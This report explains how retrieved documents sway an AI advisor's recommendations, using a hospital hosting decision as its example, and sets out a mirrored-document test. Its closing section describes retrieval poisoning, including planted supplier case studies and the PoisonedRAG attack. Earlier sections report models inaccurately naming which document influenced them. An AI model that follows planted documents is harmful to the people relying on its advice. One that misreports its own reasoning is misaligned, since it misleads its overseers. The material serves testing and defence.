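Naphade designed GroupQA to measure that weight. It contains 1,635 questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions from a list of 95 subjects. Naphade kept the paragraph from each web page that was closest in meaning to the question. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled the documents as supporting yes, supporting no or neutral, and Naphade dropped the neutral documents and any questions on which the two models disagreed. A manual check of 100 labels found 99 correct. The average question has 4.5 documents for yes and 4.7 for no. Many of the questions have a factual answer in principle, so they are only loosely similar to the hosting question.

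Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents. For 200 questions, Naphade then gave the model up to ten documents that all opposed its answer. Depending on the condition, the documents were either all different or rewordings of a single document.

| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Average number needed | Answers changed by paraphrases | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
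| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

The paraphrases changed more answers in every model. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly. But each change took more documents with the paraphrases, which seems odd if they were more persuasive.

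The explanation is probably that the average covers only the answers that changed, and that one condition had more documents to show than the other. A typical question has four or five different documents on one side, but the paraphrases could continue up to ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that different documents change 50 answers out of 100 with the first document, 10 with the second and 5 with the third, and then run out. That is 65 changes, at an average of 1.3 documents. Paraphrases change 45, 12 and 5 answers at the same points, and another 8 with the sixth document, for 70 changes at an average of 1.9. The 8 late changes raise both the total and the average for paraphrases.

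In Naphade's results for Llama-3.1-70B, different documents changed more answers than paraphrases did when the model had only one or two documents to read, so the table does not show that a paraphrase is more persuasive than new evidence. The later paraphrases are still a concern because they changed some answers without adding evidence. They had less influence when the model began with one document on each side. In that setting, different documents kept more of their effect on Llama-3.1-70B, though paraphrases sometimes still had a stronger effect on the smaller models.

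Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran a cleaner test of repetition. They gave 13 open-weight models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and named different sources. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Normally they tended to believe a government agency over a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the probability of each answer shifted:

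| Support for the social media user's version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points |
| One table, naming two users | 6 points |

Repeating the text had a large effect even when both copies came from the same user, while adding a second user without repeating the text had a small effect. Showing the table twice reversed every model's preference for the government agency. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. If the hospital's search returns a consultancy's press release and three articles that copy from it, the advisor may treat them much like four separate findings.

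Repetition affects models differently. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) showed models a simulated news feed, then asked them to rate statements, some of which had appeared in it. Gemma-3-4B rated the repeated statements as more truthful, while GPT-5-nano did not and was mildly sceptical of them. These are small models reading social media posts, so the result is weak evidence of how a large advisor would treat reports, but it does suggest that the hospital should test the model it uses.

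### Order

Many models give extra weight to whichever document comes first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models two conflicting documents on a biomedical question, then reversed their order. The reversal changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first. The difference was 19.3 percentage points for Phi-4 and 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, though the 2.1-point difference could be due to chance. The other four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and all six were fairly small.

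*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that news summaries were closer in meaning to the first article, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) traced the preference to the models' internal representations. It was present in every layer, which suggests that it arises well before the model starts choosing words. The effect was milder in GroupQA. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

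The direction of the order effect isn't universal either. Triedman and Shmatikov cite work by Su and colleagues (2024) in which larger models favoured later evidence. In Usman's matched test on office and remote work, the mix of documents mattered but their order did not.

Larger and newer models seem to have much less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 1.7 billion parameters upwards in five languages. The bias was pronounced below 32 billion parameters and much weaker in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, showed almost none. Asking a model to reason step by step also reduced it.

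Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, but the two results may be compatible. Naphade asked the model to reason after it had given its first answer, so the reasoning may only have justified that answer. The hospital's advisor should at least reason before it names an option.

### Source labels and authority

Early research focused on the content of documents. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) compared conflicting documents in pairs. According to Triedman and Shmatikov's summary, a document's relevance to the question mattered most. They also criticise the paper's prompts for not being neutral, which matters because phrasing can change an answer considerably. The models it tested are now several generations old.

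Schuster and colleagues add the question of who is speaking. Most of their 13 models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also did better. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. The researchers measured a preference as

preference = P(answer with sources named) − P(same answer with no sources named)

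and presented each pair of tables in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first would not distort the result.

Some deference to institutions is reasonable. A regulator's outage statistics deserve more trust than an anonymous post, and the two versions were equally plausible, so the models had nothing else to go on. Deference is less reasonable when the source has no special knowledge of the point at issue. For example, a ministry may say in a general strategy paper that hospitals benefit from using two suppliers, while a hospital's own engineer explains in a memo why that hospital could not staff such an arrangement. The experiment used tables of invented facts and forced choices, so it cannot show how a model would weigh those two documents.

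The words that software puts around a passage can matter as well. Many systems insert a label such as "Reference:" or "Evidence:" before each retrieved document, and the people who read the advice never see it. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, took 500 multiple-choice exam questions and added a statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. Only the label before the statement changed. This is how often GPT-5.5 gave that wrong answer:

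| Label | Bare statement | Statement inside a short passage |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 95.6% | 39.2% |
| Reference | 80.2% | 39.4% |
| None | 72.4% | 29.8% |
| Example | 11.4% | 23.2% |

Without the false statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, so it often gave the wrong answer to questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also adopted the wrong answer far more often under "Instruction" than under "Example". For an advisor that reads passages, the 16-point gap in the right-hand column is more relevant than the 84-point gap for GPT-5.5.

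The label also mattered less when the model could work out the answer. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted a misleading earlier solution. The hosting question can't be worked out this way, so labels might have some influence on the answer, but Zhu and colleagues did not test contested questions. Giving every passage the same label would at least keep the label from favouring one of them.

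### The model's prior leaning

A model may already favour an answer before it reads any documents. Before Triedman and Shmatikov supplied any arguments, the models they tested took the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%). The five fully tested models all leaned strongly the same way on 21 of the 107 issues and disagreed sharply on another 12. For instance, Claude Opus 4 strongly opposed school uniforms, unlike the others.

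All five models also took the "pro" side on most issues, from 57.7% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is hard to interpret because the website's editors decided which side of each issue to call "pro". It could mean that the models tend to approve of whatever someone proposes, which would matter to a board that asks whether it should adopt a plan.

An advisor's own leaning can also affect what it adds when the documents leave gaps. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) examined unsupported sentences in models' answers about news articles. When the article leaned right, an automatic classifier judged that most of these sentences leaned left: 60.3% for Llama, 61.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 62.8% for Mistral and 65.5% for DeepSeek. An advisor that finds little about in-house hosting in its documents could similarly fill the gap with claims that reflect its training.

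Naphade argues that leanings become much harder to shift as models grow. The paper measures this with "plasticity", which it defines as

plasticity = average of |P(yes with documents) − P(yes without documents)|

Plasticity is an absolute value, so a move towards yes counts the same as an equal move towards no. The reported plasticity is 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, about ten times as high. If this is right, there is little point in retrieving documents for a large model.

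But Naphade seems to have calculated the reported plasticities by subtracting one average from another. Llama's average probability of answering yes was 0.681 without documents and 0.688 with them, a difference of 0.007. DeepSeek's rose from 0.551 to 0.629, a difference of 0.078. These differences almost exactly match the reported plasticities. When averages are subtracted, opposite movements cancel. If one answer goes from 20% to 80% and another from 80% to 20%, the average does not change, although both answers have moved by 60 points.

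The rates of changed answers support this reading. Given all the documents for a question, Llama-3.1-70B changed 12.1% of its answers. If its average absolute movement were 0.0074, those answers could have moved by an average of only about 6 percentage points, even if none of the others had moved. The evidence is clearer for Gemini-2.5-FL, which changed 21.5% of its answers, more than any other model, although its average probability rose by only 0.001. Naphade counted changes in the written answers and measured probabilities separately, so the two need not match exactly, but it is hard to see how they could differ this much.

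The paper also fits a curve to ten Llama and Qwen models:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This gives about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Larger models move only about a fifth less on this curve, and size accounts for less than half of the variation between the ten models. The document sets were close to evenly balanced, so there was no reason to expect large movements. When all the documents opposed its answer, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer 62.9% of the time.

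Triedman and Shmatikov found almost the opposite. In the Grok 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, a single dissenting argument swayed the smaller model less than the larger one. So the hospital shouldn't assume that a bigger model will give advice that is either more stable or more responsive.

A model can follow a bad document even when it could probably have answered correctly without it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, took 500 factual questions about common misconceptions and gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the misconception as its only retrieved text. It answered 15% correctly. They did not record its accuracy on the same questions without the text, so the size of the drop is unknown. When they had the model compare the text with its own knowledge before answering, accuracy rose to 62%. But in a separate set of tests, the same procedure cut accuracy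 on undistorted documents from 84.9% to 67.2%.

The advisor's prior leaning also affects which documents are worth testing. If it already favors B without any documents, it has little room to move further towards B, so testing documents that support A or C would show more about how easily its position moves.

### Asking the advisor which document mattered

Naphade used Llama-3.1-70B and 200 questions to test whether a board can learn which document persuaded its advisor by asking it. For each question, Naphade asked the model to name the document whose removal would make the most difference. Naphade then removed each document in turn, measured the change in the probability of a yes answer, and compared the results with the model's choice.

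The model was right on 26% of the questions, compared with the roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents. Some of its errors may be minor, since two documents can have almost equal effects. Still, a board that relied on this model's account would usually look at the wrong document.

Models' general statements about sources can be unreliable too. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with how the models had resolved conflicts between them. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly favoured one kind of source when asked and the other kind when resolving conflicts.

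An advisor's written explanation of how it weighed its documents may also have little to do with its recommendation. Chen and colleagues had models write out how they resolved a conflict between a document and their own knowledge, then inserted a false statement that there was no conflict and the model would trust the document completely. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28%, while the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 barely changed. The Claude models may have been right to ignore an obviously bad step, but their answers evidently did not depend much on the explanation they appeared to follow.

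Removing a document and asking the question again is slower than asking the advisor what influenced it, but it measures the document's effect directly. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and newer ones may describe their sources more accurately. The hospital can check this by comparing its advisor's account with how the answer changes when the document is removed.

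## Testing how far the position depends on the documents

The hospital can measure how far its advisor's recommendation depends on documents without knowing the right answer to the hosting question. Staff give the advisor a set of retrieved documents that favours one option, then a set that favours the opposing option, and compare the recommendations. The two sets, called mirrored sets, are matched in length, strength and tone.

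Usman developed a short test of this kind, the counterfactual evidence audit, and checked whether its results predicted how models would behave with many more documents. A version for the hospital's advisor has seven steps:

1. Fix the model version, the standing instructions, the wording of the question and the descriptions of the options.
2. Ask the question without any documents, to get the no-document baseline.
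3. Repeat the identical run about 20 times, to see how much the answers vary by themselves.
4. Build mirrored sets from documents about hospital hosting.
5. Run the advisor 20 times on each side and compare the recommendations.
6. Repeat the comparison with the search step switched on.
7. Test again after any change to the model, the prompt or the document store.

### The baseline and its noise

The baseline shows whether the advisor would have recommended B anyway. If the advisor's instructions tell it to use only the retrieved documents, it may refuse to answer when there are none. Staff can drop that rule for the baseline, or let the search run and return nothing. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide refund and warranty claims after seeing similar past cases. They sensibly measured both conditions separately,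 because a model might treat an empty search as information.

The hospital should also allow "no recommendation" as a fourth answer and count it separately, because a forced choice would hide the advisor's indecision. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for a preference, and they gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that in strategy research by Romasanta and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes rejected the choice between two strategies and recommended both. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of refusals by recalculating their results with every refusal counted as in favour, then as neutral, then as against. The direction of their main finding did not change.

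Identical runs vary most when the model gives similar probabilities to several answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the probability of each word changed between identical runs on several chips. The change was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Contested decisions probably produce these middling probabilities more often than factual questions do, so the hospital should expect plenty of variation between runs. It should run the test at the temperature its advisor normally uses.

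### Building mirrored sets

Usman started with 100 short posts about remote work, all written by the small model Gemma 4-e4b. The posts took five positions, from strongly in favour of offices to strongly in favour of remote work, with 20 posts for each position. Each group of 20 had five calm, five measured, five heated and five inflammatory posts, so Usman could draw the same mixture of strength and tone from each side.

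The hospital has to build its own sets, because an advisor's response to posts about remote work may be a poor guide to its response to outage reports. Suppose staff collect 15 documents that favour a single supplier and 15 that favour in-house hosting. They need both sets because the advisor already leans towards B and has little room to move further that way. They can pair documents of the same type across the two sets, such as two outage reports or two cost estimates. The documents in a pair should be similar in length, kind of source and number of independent facts, since models respond to repetition and authority. They should also occupy the same place in the list, because Naphade found that early documents can anchor the answer. A few colleagues who do not know the purpose of the test should then rate each document's strength and tone, so that staff can drop pairs with unequal ratings.

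If the real evidence is much better on one side, the mirrored sets will misrepresent it. This is acceptable for a test of influence, which isn't meant to show what the evidence supports. Yao and colleagues matched their material more closely by writing near-copies of one case with a few details changed. The hospital could do the same with an outage report, but it should keep the fictional versions well away from the live store, where the advisor could retrieve one and treat it as fact.

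### Calculating the contrast

The hosting options do not form a natural scale, but staff can order them by how far each one moves the group away from relying on a single supplier. They code A as 0, B as 1 and C as 2. Here are some invented results from 20 runs in each condition:

| Documents | A (0) | B (1) | C (2) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five favouring one supplier | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0.45 |
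| None | 2 | 16 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Five mirrored documents favouring in-house hosting | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1.25 |

The first mean is (12 × 0 + 7 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.45. Usman's measure of influence is the average difference between the two sides of a mirrored pair:

contrast = (1/n) × Σ [Y(first set) − Y(mirrored set)]

Y is the code of the recommended option and n is the number of paired runs. The hospital's contrast is 0.45 − 1.25 = −0.80. The first set favours the option with the lower code, so a negative contrast means the recommendation followed the documents. An advisor that always recommended the option its documents favoured would score −2, and one whose average answer was the same with both sets would score 0.

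The coding arbitrarily treats the step from A to B as equal to the step from B to C. Staff should therefore also report the counts, which readers can understand without a scale. In this example, the advisor recommended A in 60% of runs with one set of documents and 15% with the other. For questions with only two sides, the difference between two stance scores serves the same purpose.

The documents favouring supplier A moved the mean from the baseline by 0.45 − 1.00 = −0.55, and the mirrored documents favouring C moved it by 1.25 − 1.00 = +0.25. This difference could suggest that the advisor is easier to push towards A than towards C, but it does not establish it.

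### Separating influence from noise

Repeated runs help guard against that kind of conclusion. If the true rates match the invented counts, two batches of 20 no-document runs would differ by up to about 0.28 by chance alone in 19 cases out of 20. The 0.25 shift towards C is within that range.

Running each set of documents only once would be much less reliable. At these rates, staff would miss the effect 27% of the time, because both runs would recommend the same option, and see it reversed 8% of the time, because each run would recommend the option the other set supports.

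A bootstrap interval puts a range on the contrast. A computer draws 20 answers at random from the 20 that the advisor gave with the first set, putting each one back before drawing the next. It does the same for the mirrored set and calculates the contrast, then repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the hospital's counts:

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
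|---|---|---|
| Contrast between the two sets | −0.80 | −1.20 to −0.40 |
| Shift from baseline, one-supplier documents | −0.55 | −0.9 to −0.2 |
| Shift from baseline, in-house documents | +0.25 | −0.1 to +0.6 |
| Difference in size between the shifts | 0.30 | −0.3 to +0.9 |

The contrast is clearly different from 0, so the documents moved the advisor. But the last interval includes 0, so these runs do not show that A is the easier direction. An earlier version of the research made a similar claim, that documents moved models more easily in one direction than the other, but Usman had to withdraw it after measuring baselines directly.

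Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared ways of calculating intervals and found that, in small samples, bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than stated. An interval that only just excludes 0 after 20 runs should therefore count as inconclusive.

A larger problem is that the first interval covers only the noise in repeated runs. If staff used one pair of sets 20 times, the interval applies only to those ten documents, and another ten might have had less effect. Suppose staff had instead used five different pairs, with four runs per set, and got the same total counts. Their contrasts could have been −1.75, −1.25, −0.75, −0.25 and 0. The average is still −0.80, but resampling whole pairs gives an interval from −1.35 to −0.25. This interval is more appropriate if the hospital wants to know about documents it hasn't tested.

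In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. When they treated all the runs as independent, the intervals for predicting performance on new problems were about half as wide as they should have been. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model, which suggests that the hospital should write more pairs rather than just rerun the same ones. Yang and colleagues also avoided treating related results as independent, by resampling whole topics instead of individual questions.

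The results in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, give more support for repeating runs. When Wang compared models question by question, variation between repeated answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On one programming test, an ordinary comparison could detect a difference between two models only if it was about 11 points or more. Pairing the models' answers to each question and averaging repeated answers lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The hospital's contrast is also a paired comparison, so Wang's result may be the more relevant one, but both studies used questions with right answers. Two or three runs on each pair would show which source of noise is larger for the hospital's own advisor.

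Usman dealt with the problem by drawing new mirrored sets for each of the 20 runs, so each difference reflected both the selection of posts and the model's own variation.

### What Usman found

Usman first tested whether the mix of documents, rather than their order, could change a model's decision. In each run, the model read 50 posts, five at a time, and then chose an office-based, hybrid or remote-first policy. Ten of the posts were always neutral, and the other 40 were all pro-office, all pro-remote or evenly split between the two.

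Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, chose remote-first in all 50 balanced runs and all 50 pro-remote runs. With mostly pro-office posts, it chose hybrid in 34 of 50 runs, a contrast of −0.68 (95% interval −0.80 to −0.54). When Usman kept the same 50 posts and changed only their order, the contrast was −0.06 and not statistically significant (p = 0.502).

The main experiment covered six decisions: where staff work, how much to invest in offices, where to hire, how to judge performance, when to grant exceptions and how to organise teams. Each decision had an office-centred, a middle and a remote-centred option. In some runs the models read five posts from one side. In others they read a separate set of 45 posts, of which 35 leaned one way and ten were neutral. Usman developed the method on four families of open models and kept three others (LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus) for the final test, which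 gave 18 combinations of model and decision.

For each combination, Usman predicted that the 45-post contrast would equal the five-post contrast. The rank correlation between the two contrasts was 0.855, where 1 would mean that both put the 18 combinations in the same order. The average error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for always predicting no effect. A later check ruled out that some decisions are just easier to sway in every model, since using each decision's average effect in the four development families as the prediction gave an error of 0.369.

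Usman also tried a simple rule, which flags a combination if its five-post contrast is at least 0.20 in either direction:

| | Moved by at least 0.20 with 45 posts | Moved by less |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 5 |

The absence of false alarms slightly overstates the rule's accuracy because the rule ignores direction. For LFM2.5 on office investment, the contrast was +0.20 with five posts and −0.30 with 45, yet this counts as a correct flag. The four misses were not all trivial either, since two of Apertus's decisions had contrasts of only 0.05 in absolute size with five posts but 0.35 with 45.

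These models had read the posts as a social media feed and reacted to each one before deciding. An institutional advisor works differently, so Usman also gave all seven families the same 45 posts as a single file of retrieved documents. The table shows each model's average over the six decisions. The last column shows how far the model moved from the baseline on average, in either direction, when it read 20 documents from each side and five neutral ones.

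| Model | Five posts | 45 posts in a feed | 45 retrieved documents | Movement with balanced documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Granite 4 | −0.57 | −0.62 | −0.82 | 0.24 |
| Apertus | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.56 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.53 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 3 | −0.68 | −0.83 | −1.02 | 0.48 |
| Nemotron 3 | −0.57 | −0.65 | −0.83 | 0.12 |

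Models that moved more with the feed also tended to move more with retrieved documents (rank correlation 0.750, p = 0.033). The five-post test had a weaker correlation with movement under retrieved documents (0.631), which with only seven models missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.071). Five of the seven moved further with retrieved documents than with the feed, and GLM-4.7 went from almost no effect with the feed to a contrast of −0.33 with retrieved documents. The hospital should therefore run its short test in the format its advisor uses, as Usman recommends.

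The last column shows why the baseline is needed even when the documents are balanced. LFM2.5's decisions hardly differed between pro-office and pro-remote documents, but balanced documents moved them by an average of 0.36. Some of this movement is noise. The average ignores the direction of each change, so random variation alone would put it above 0. The values near 0.12 may be mostly noise, but 0.36 and 0.48 are harder to explain that way.

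Usman also tested a warning that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint, along with an instruction to judge each claim on its merits. Across the seven models, this reduced the average size of the contrast by only 0.025 (p = 0.281). The contrast shrank by 0.175 in OLMo 3, and the changes in the other six models cancelled out. A hospital that adds such a warning to its advisor's instructions should not assume the problem is solved.

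Finally, Usman tested three tiers of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, inside OpenAI's Codex agent. With 45 documents, none of the 18 contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest was −0.40, for both Sol and Luna on performance policy. Sol's uncorrected interval for that decision ran from −0.60 to −0.20, so the corrected result (p = 0.149) is only weak evidence that the documents had no effect.

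The short test ranked the GPT-5.6 contrasts well (rank correlation 0.951) but greatly overstated their size. With five documents, Luna's contrasts were between 0.65 and 0.75 in size for every decision. The 0.20 rule would have flagged all 12 of Sol's and Luna's decisions, although only three moved that far with 45 documents. The smaller contrasts with 45 documents aren't entirely reassuring for the hospital, because its advisor reads about five passages at a time, which is closer to the short test.

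All these results come from one field, and the posts were synthetic and thin. One typical pro-office post asserts, without evidence, that organic collaboration in a shared office is irreplaceable. No independent raters checked that opposing posts were equally persuasive, and the model that wrote them was also one of those tested in the matched controls. The forced choice between three options may have exaggerated some effects and hidden others. Usman first let the models answer the main experiment in free text, but 71 of 700 runs repeatedly failed to produce an answer in a usable form, so Usman collected every decision again in a fixed format. The study gives good reason to believe that short tests can find susceptible advisors, but its numbers are a poor guide for a hospital choosing a host.

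### Testing the full system

So far, staff have chosen the advisor's documents. In normal use, the search step chooses them, and it might never return the mirrored documents, or might return them with others that cancel their effect. To test this, staff can make two copies of the document store, add a different side of the mirrored documents to each, and ask the advisor the usual question with each copy. They should record which documents the search returned in every run. If the answers no longer differ because the search didn't return the added documents, the model may still be just as easy to sway, and a differently worded question could retrieve them.

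Yao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with retrieval switched on. They wrote requests that the model sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and stored 780 invented past cases, from which a keyword search chose three for each request. Changing the decisions recorded in those three cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 71 percentage points. When the researchers left out of the store the cases they had written as near-copies of the request, the effect fell to 25.1 points. The effect therefore depended heavily on how closely the stored cases resembled the request, which only a test with the search switched on could have revealed. The hospital's store may include minutes of earlier hosting decisions, which an advisor could follow in a similar way.

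Usman recommends full tests for every decision that the short test flags and for a sample of those it does not. For the hospital, the sample might include questions about backup suppliers or staffing. A board about to vote will also want to know how secure the recommendation in front of it is, which requires tests on that recommendation's own documents.

### Misreading the results

A contrast of 0 can come from a model that always picks the middle option, as Gemma 4-e4b did in Usman's matched controls. Staff can check for this by offering only A and C, or by asking for a score out of 100 for each option. They can also add a fact that should matter, such as the second supplier closing its nearest data centre, and see whether the recommendation changes.

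Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In one of the tests by Yao and colleagues, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" had an average effect of −3.6 points on Claude Opus 5.5's approval rate, too small to detect. But the change raised the approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. A hospital that averages over hosting, staffing and backup questions could find an effect of zero even if the advisor follows the documents on one question and reacts against them on another, so it should look at each question separately.

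Poorly matched document sets create false effects. If the documents supporting one supplier are regulators' reports and those supporting in-house hosting are blog posts, the contrast partly measures how much weight the advisor gives to regulators. Usman's first experiments had a similar flaw because the persuasive feeds were written separately and differed in relevance and rhetoric as well as stance. The later experiments therefore drew both sides from a single matched pool.

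Even well-matched documents may not push in the direction staff expect. Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions from past cases and varied only the facts. In all six of the Claude and GPT models they tested, past cases whose facts called for approval led to fewer approvals than those whose facts called for denial, by 13 to 41 points. One request concerned a holiday rental where the hot water ran out after ten minutes. When the past cases involved no hot water at all, DeepSeek described this as a minor inconvenience. The hospital could see the same effect if it shows its advisor a report on another hospital's superb in-house engineers, because its own small team may look inadequate by comparison. A positive contrast would suggest this effect, and reading a few answers should show whether it is the cause.

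An automatic judge can introduce errors when the advisor writes free text. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) had several models label the stance of 2,584 Chinese conversations as for, against or neutral. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors, but only 35 of them confused "for" with "against", and the other 620 involved the neutral label. Claude Sonnet 5 confused "for" with "against" 101 times and made 609 errors involving the neutral label. *IssueBench* (2025), which has separate labels for mostly favourable and mostly unfavourable answers, likewise found that its best automatic classifier almost never mistook one side for the other.

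Hedged answers are therefore the main risk. Suppose five of the hospital's 12 recommendations for A add that two suppliers would also be reasonable, and the judge records those five as B. The mean for that set rises from 0.45 to 0.70, and the contrast shrinks from −0.80 to −0.55, although the advisor's recommendations have not changed. The error could also create a contrast if one set of documents made the advisor hedge more than the other.

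The simplest remedy is to have the advisor put its chosen option in a separate field. If staff still need a judge, they should use a model from a different developer than the advisor's. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three judges, from China, the EU and the US, because a model's political leanings can affect its labels. People should also check a sample of the labels, though they won't always agree with one another. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the median human rating and the median rating from three automatic judges fell on the same side of neutral for 80.5% of 200 answers. The human raters agreed with one another about as well as the judges did.

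An advisor may still be swayed by one-sided documents even if the test result is negative. The 0.20 rule missed four of the 13 combinations that moved substantially. With as much noise as in the hospital's example, 20 runs per side would often miss a true contrast of −0.30. The documents may also have been too weak, or the advisor may depend on a kind of document that staff didn't think to include. The hospital can conclude only that, on this question, these document sets had no effect larger than the interval allows.

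### When to test again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes that can alter a system's behaviour while the surrounding software stays the same, including a new model version, a revised prompt template, a different retrieval pipeline and an updated collection of documents. Each should trigger a new test. Since staff may add files to the document store every day, the hospital needs a threshold for retesting. It could test after any large import, or when one source's share of the documents on a topic has grown noticeably.

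Results from one model are a poor guide to how its replacement will behave, even within the same family. Yao and colleagues changed the recorded decisions in one set of past cases to "approve". This raised approvals by 28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but they found no such increase for Claude Opus 5.5. A hospital that switched between these models to save money could unknowingly change how much past cases sway its advisor.

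*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers periodically update hosted models without always publishing a list of changes. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had changed without notice, but the study was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. A monthly test would still be an easy precaution. *AI Assurance* also treats changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest case, and recommends testing each change alone before testing them together.

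*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of questions, which allows comparison over time, and on a fresh set, which can reveal problems that the fixed one misses. It measures drift as

D = probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same request

*RADE* applies this to types of outcome, such as answering a question or passing it to a person, but the hospital could apply it to the recommended option. If the most common recommendation changes on 6 of 40 standing questions, D is 0.15, and staff should read those answers. A change may be an improvement, so a value above 0 isn't a failure in itself.

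Noise affects D too. With the hospital's baseline of 2 A, 16 B and 2 C, two single runs of an unchanged advisor would disagree 34% of the time. Staff should compare the most common answer from several runs, and calculate D between two batches from the old version to see how large D is when nothing has changed. They also need to repeat the mirrored sets, because an update can leave every baseline recommendation the same and still make the advisor much easier to sway.

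## Guarding against planted and one-sided documents

If the hospital's tests show that its advisor follows the documents it retrieves, anyone who can change those documents can change the advice. Several of those people have a stake in the hosting decision.

### Who could tilt the documents

Suppliers have the most obvious motive to plant documents. A cloud company bidding for the contract can attach ten glowing case studies to its bid, and if staff file the bid in the advisor's document store, the advisor will search the case studies along with the outage logs. If the advisor also searches the web, the company only has to publish the case studies online. Campaigners can do the same for a cause. A privacy group that wants hospitals to keep patient data in-house might publish a guide that is honest and well sourced but leaves out staffing.

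Insiders have the easiest access to the document store. The head of IT, who prefers A, could upload a dozen reports the week before the board meets, perhaps sincerely believing that the store lacked them. Sometimes the documents are one-sided even though nobody has tried to influence the decision. For example, the consultants who sell two-supplier migrations may publish more than everyone else.

A planted document is one that someone has added or altered so that the advisor will retrieve it and favour the option that person wants. The model receives only text, and a planted case study can be word for word the same as one that a supplier published as ordinary marketing. A defence that depends on detecting bad intent will therefore miss one-sided documents that consultants publish to market their services. In Usman's experiments, selecting ordinary one-sided posts shifted a susceptible model's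 decisions without any planted document.

### What planted documents do to answers

Early research concerned false answers to factual questions. Yang and colleagues describe the best-known case, PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker added five malicious texts per question to a store of millions of documents, and the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time. An attacker evidently needs to control only the few documents that reach the model for one question. But people can check a factual answer against another source, and a recommendation is much harder to check that way.

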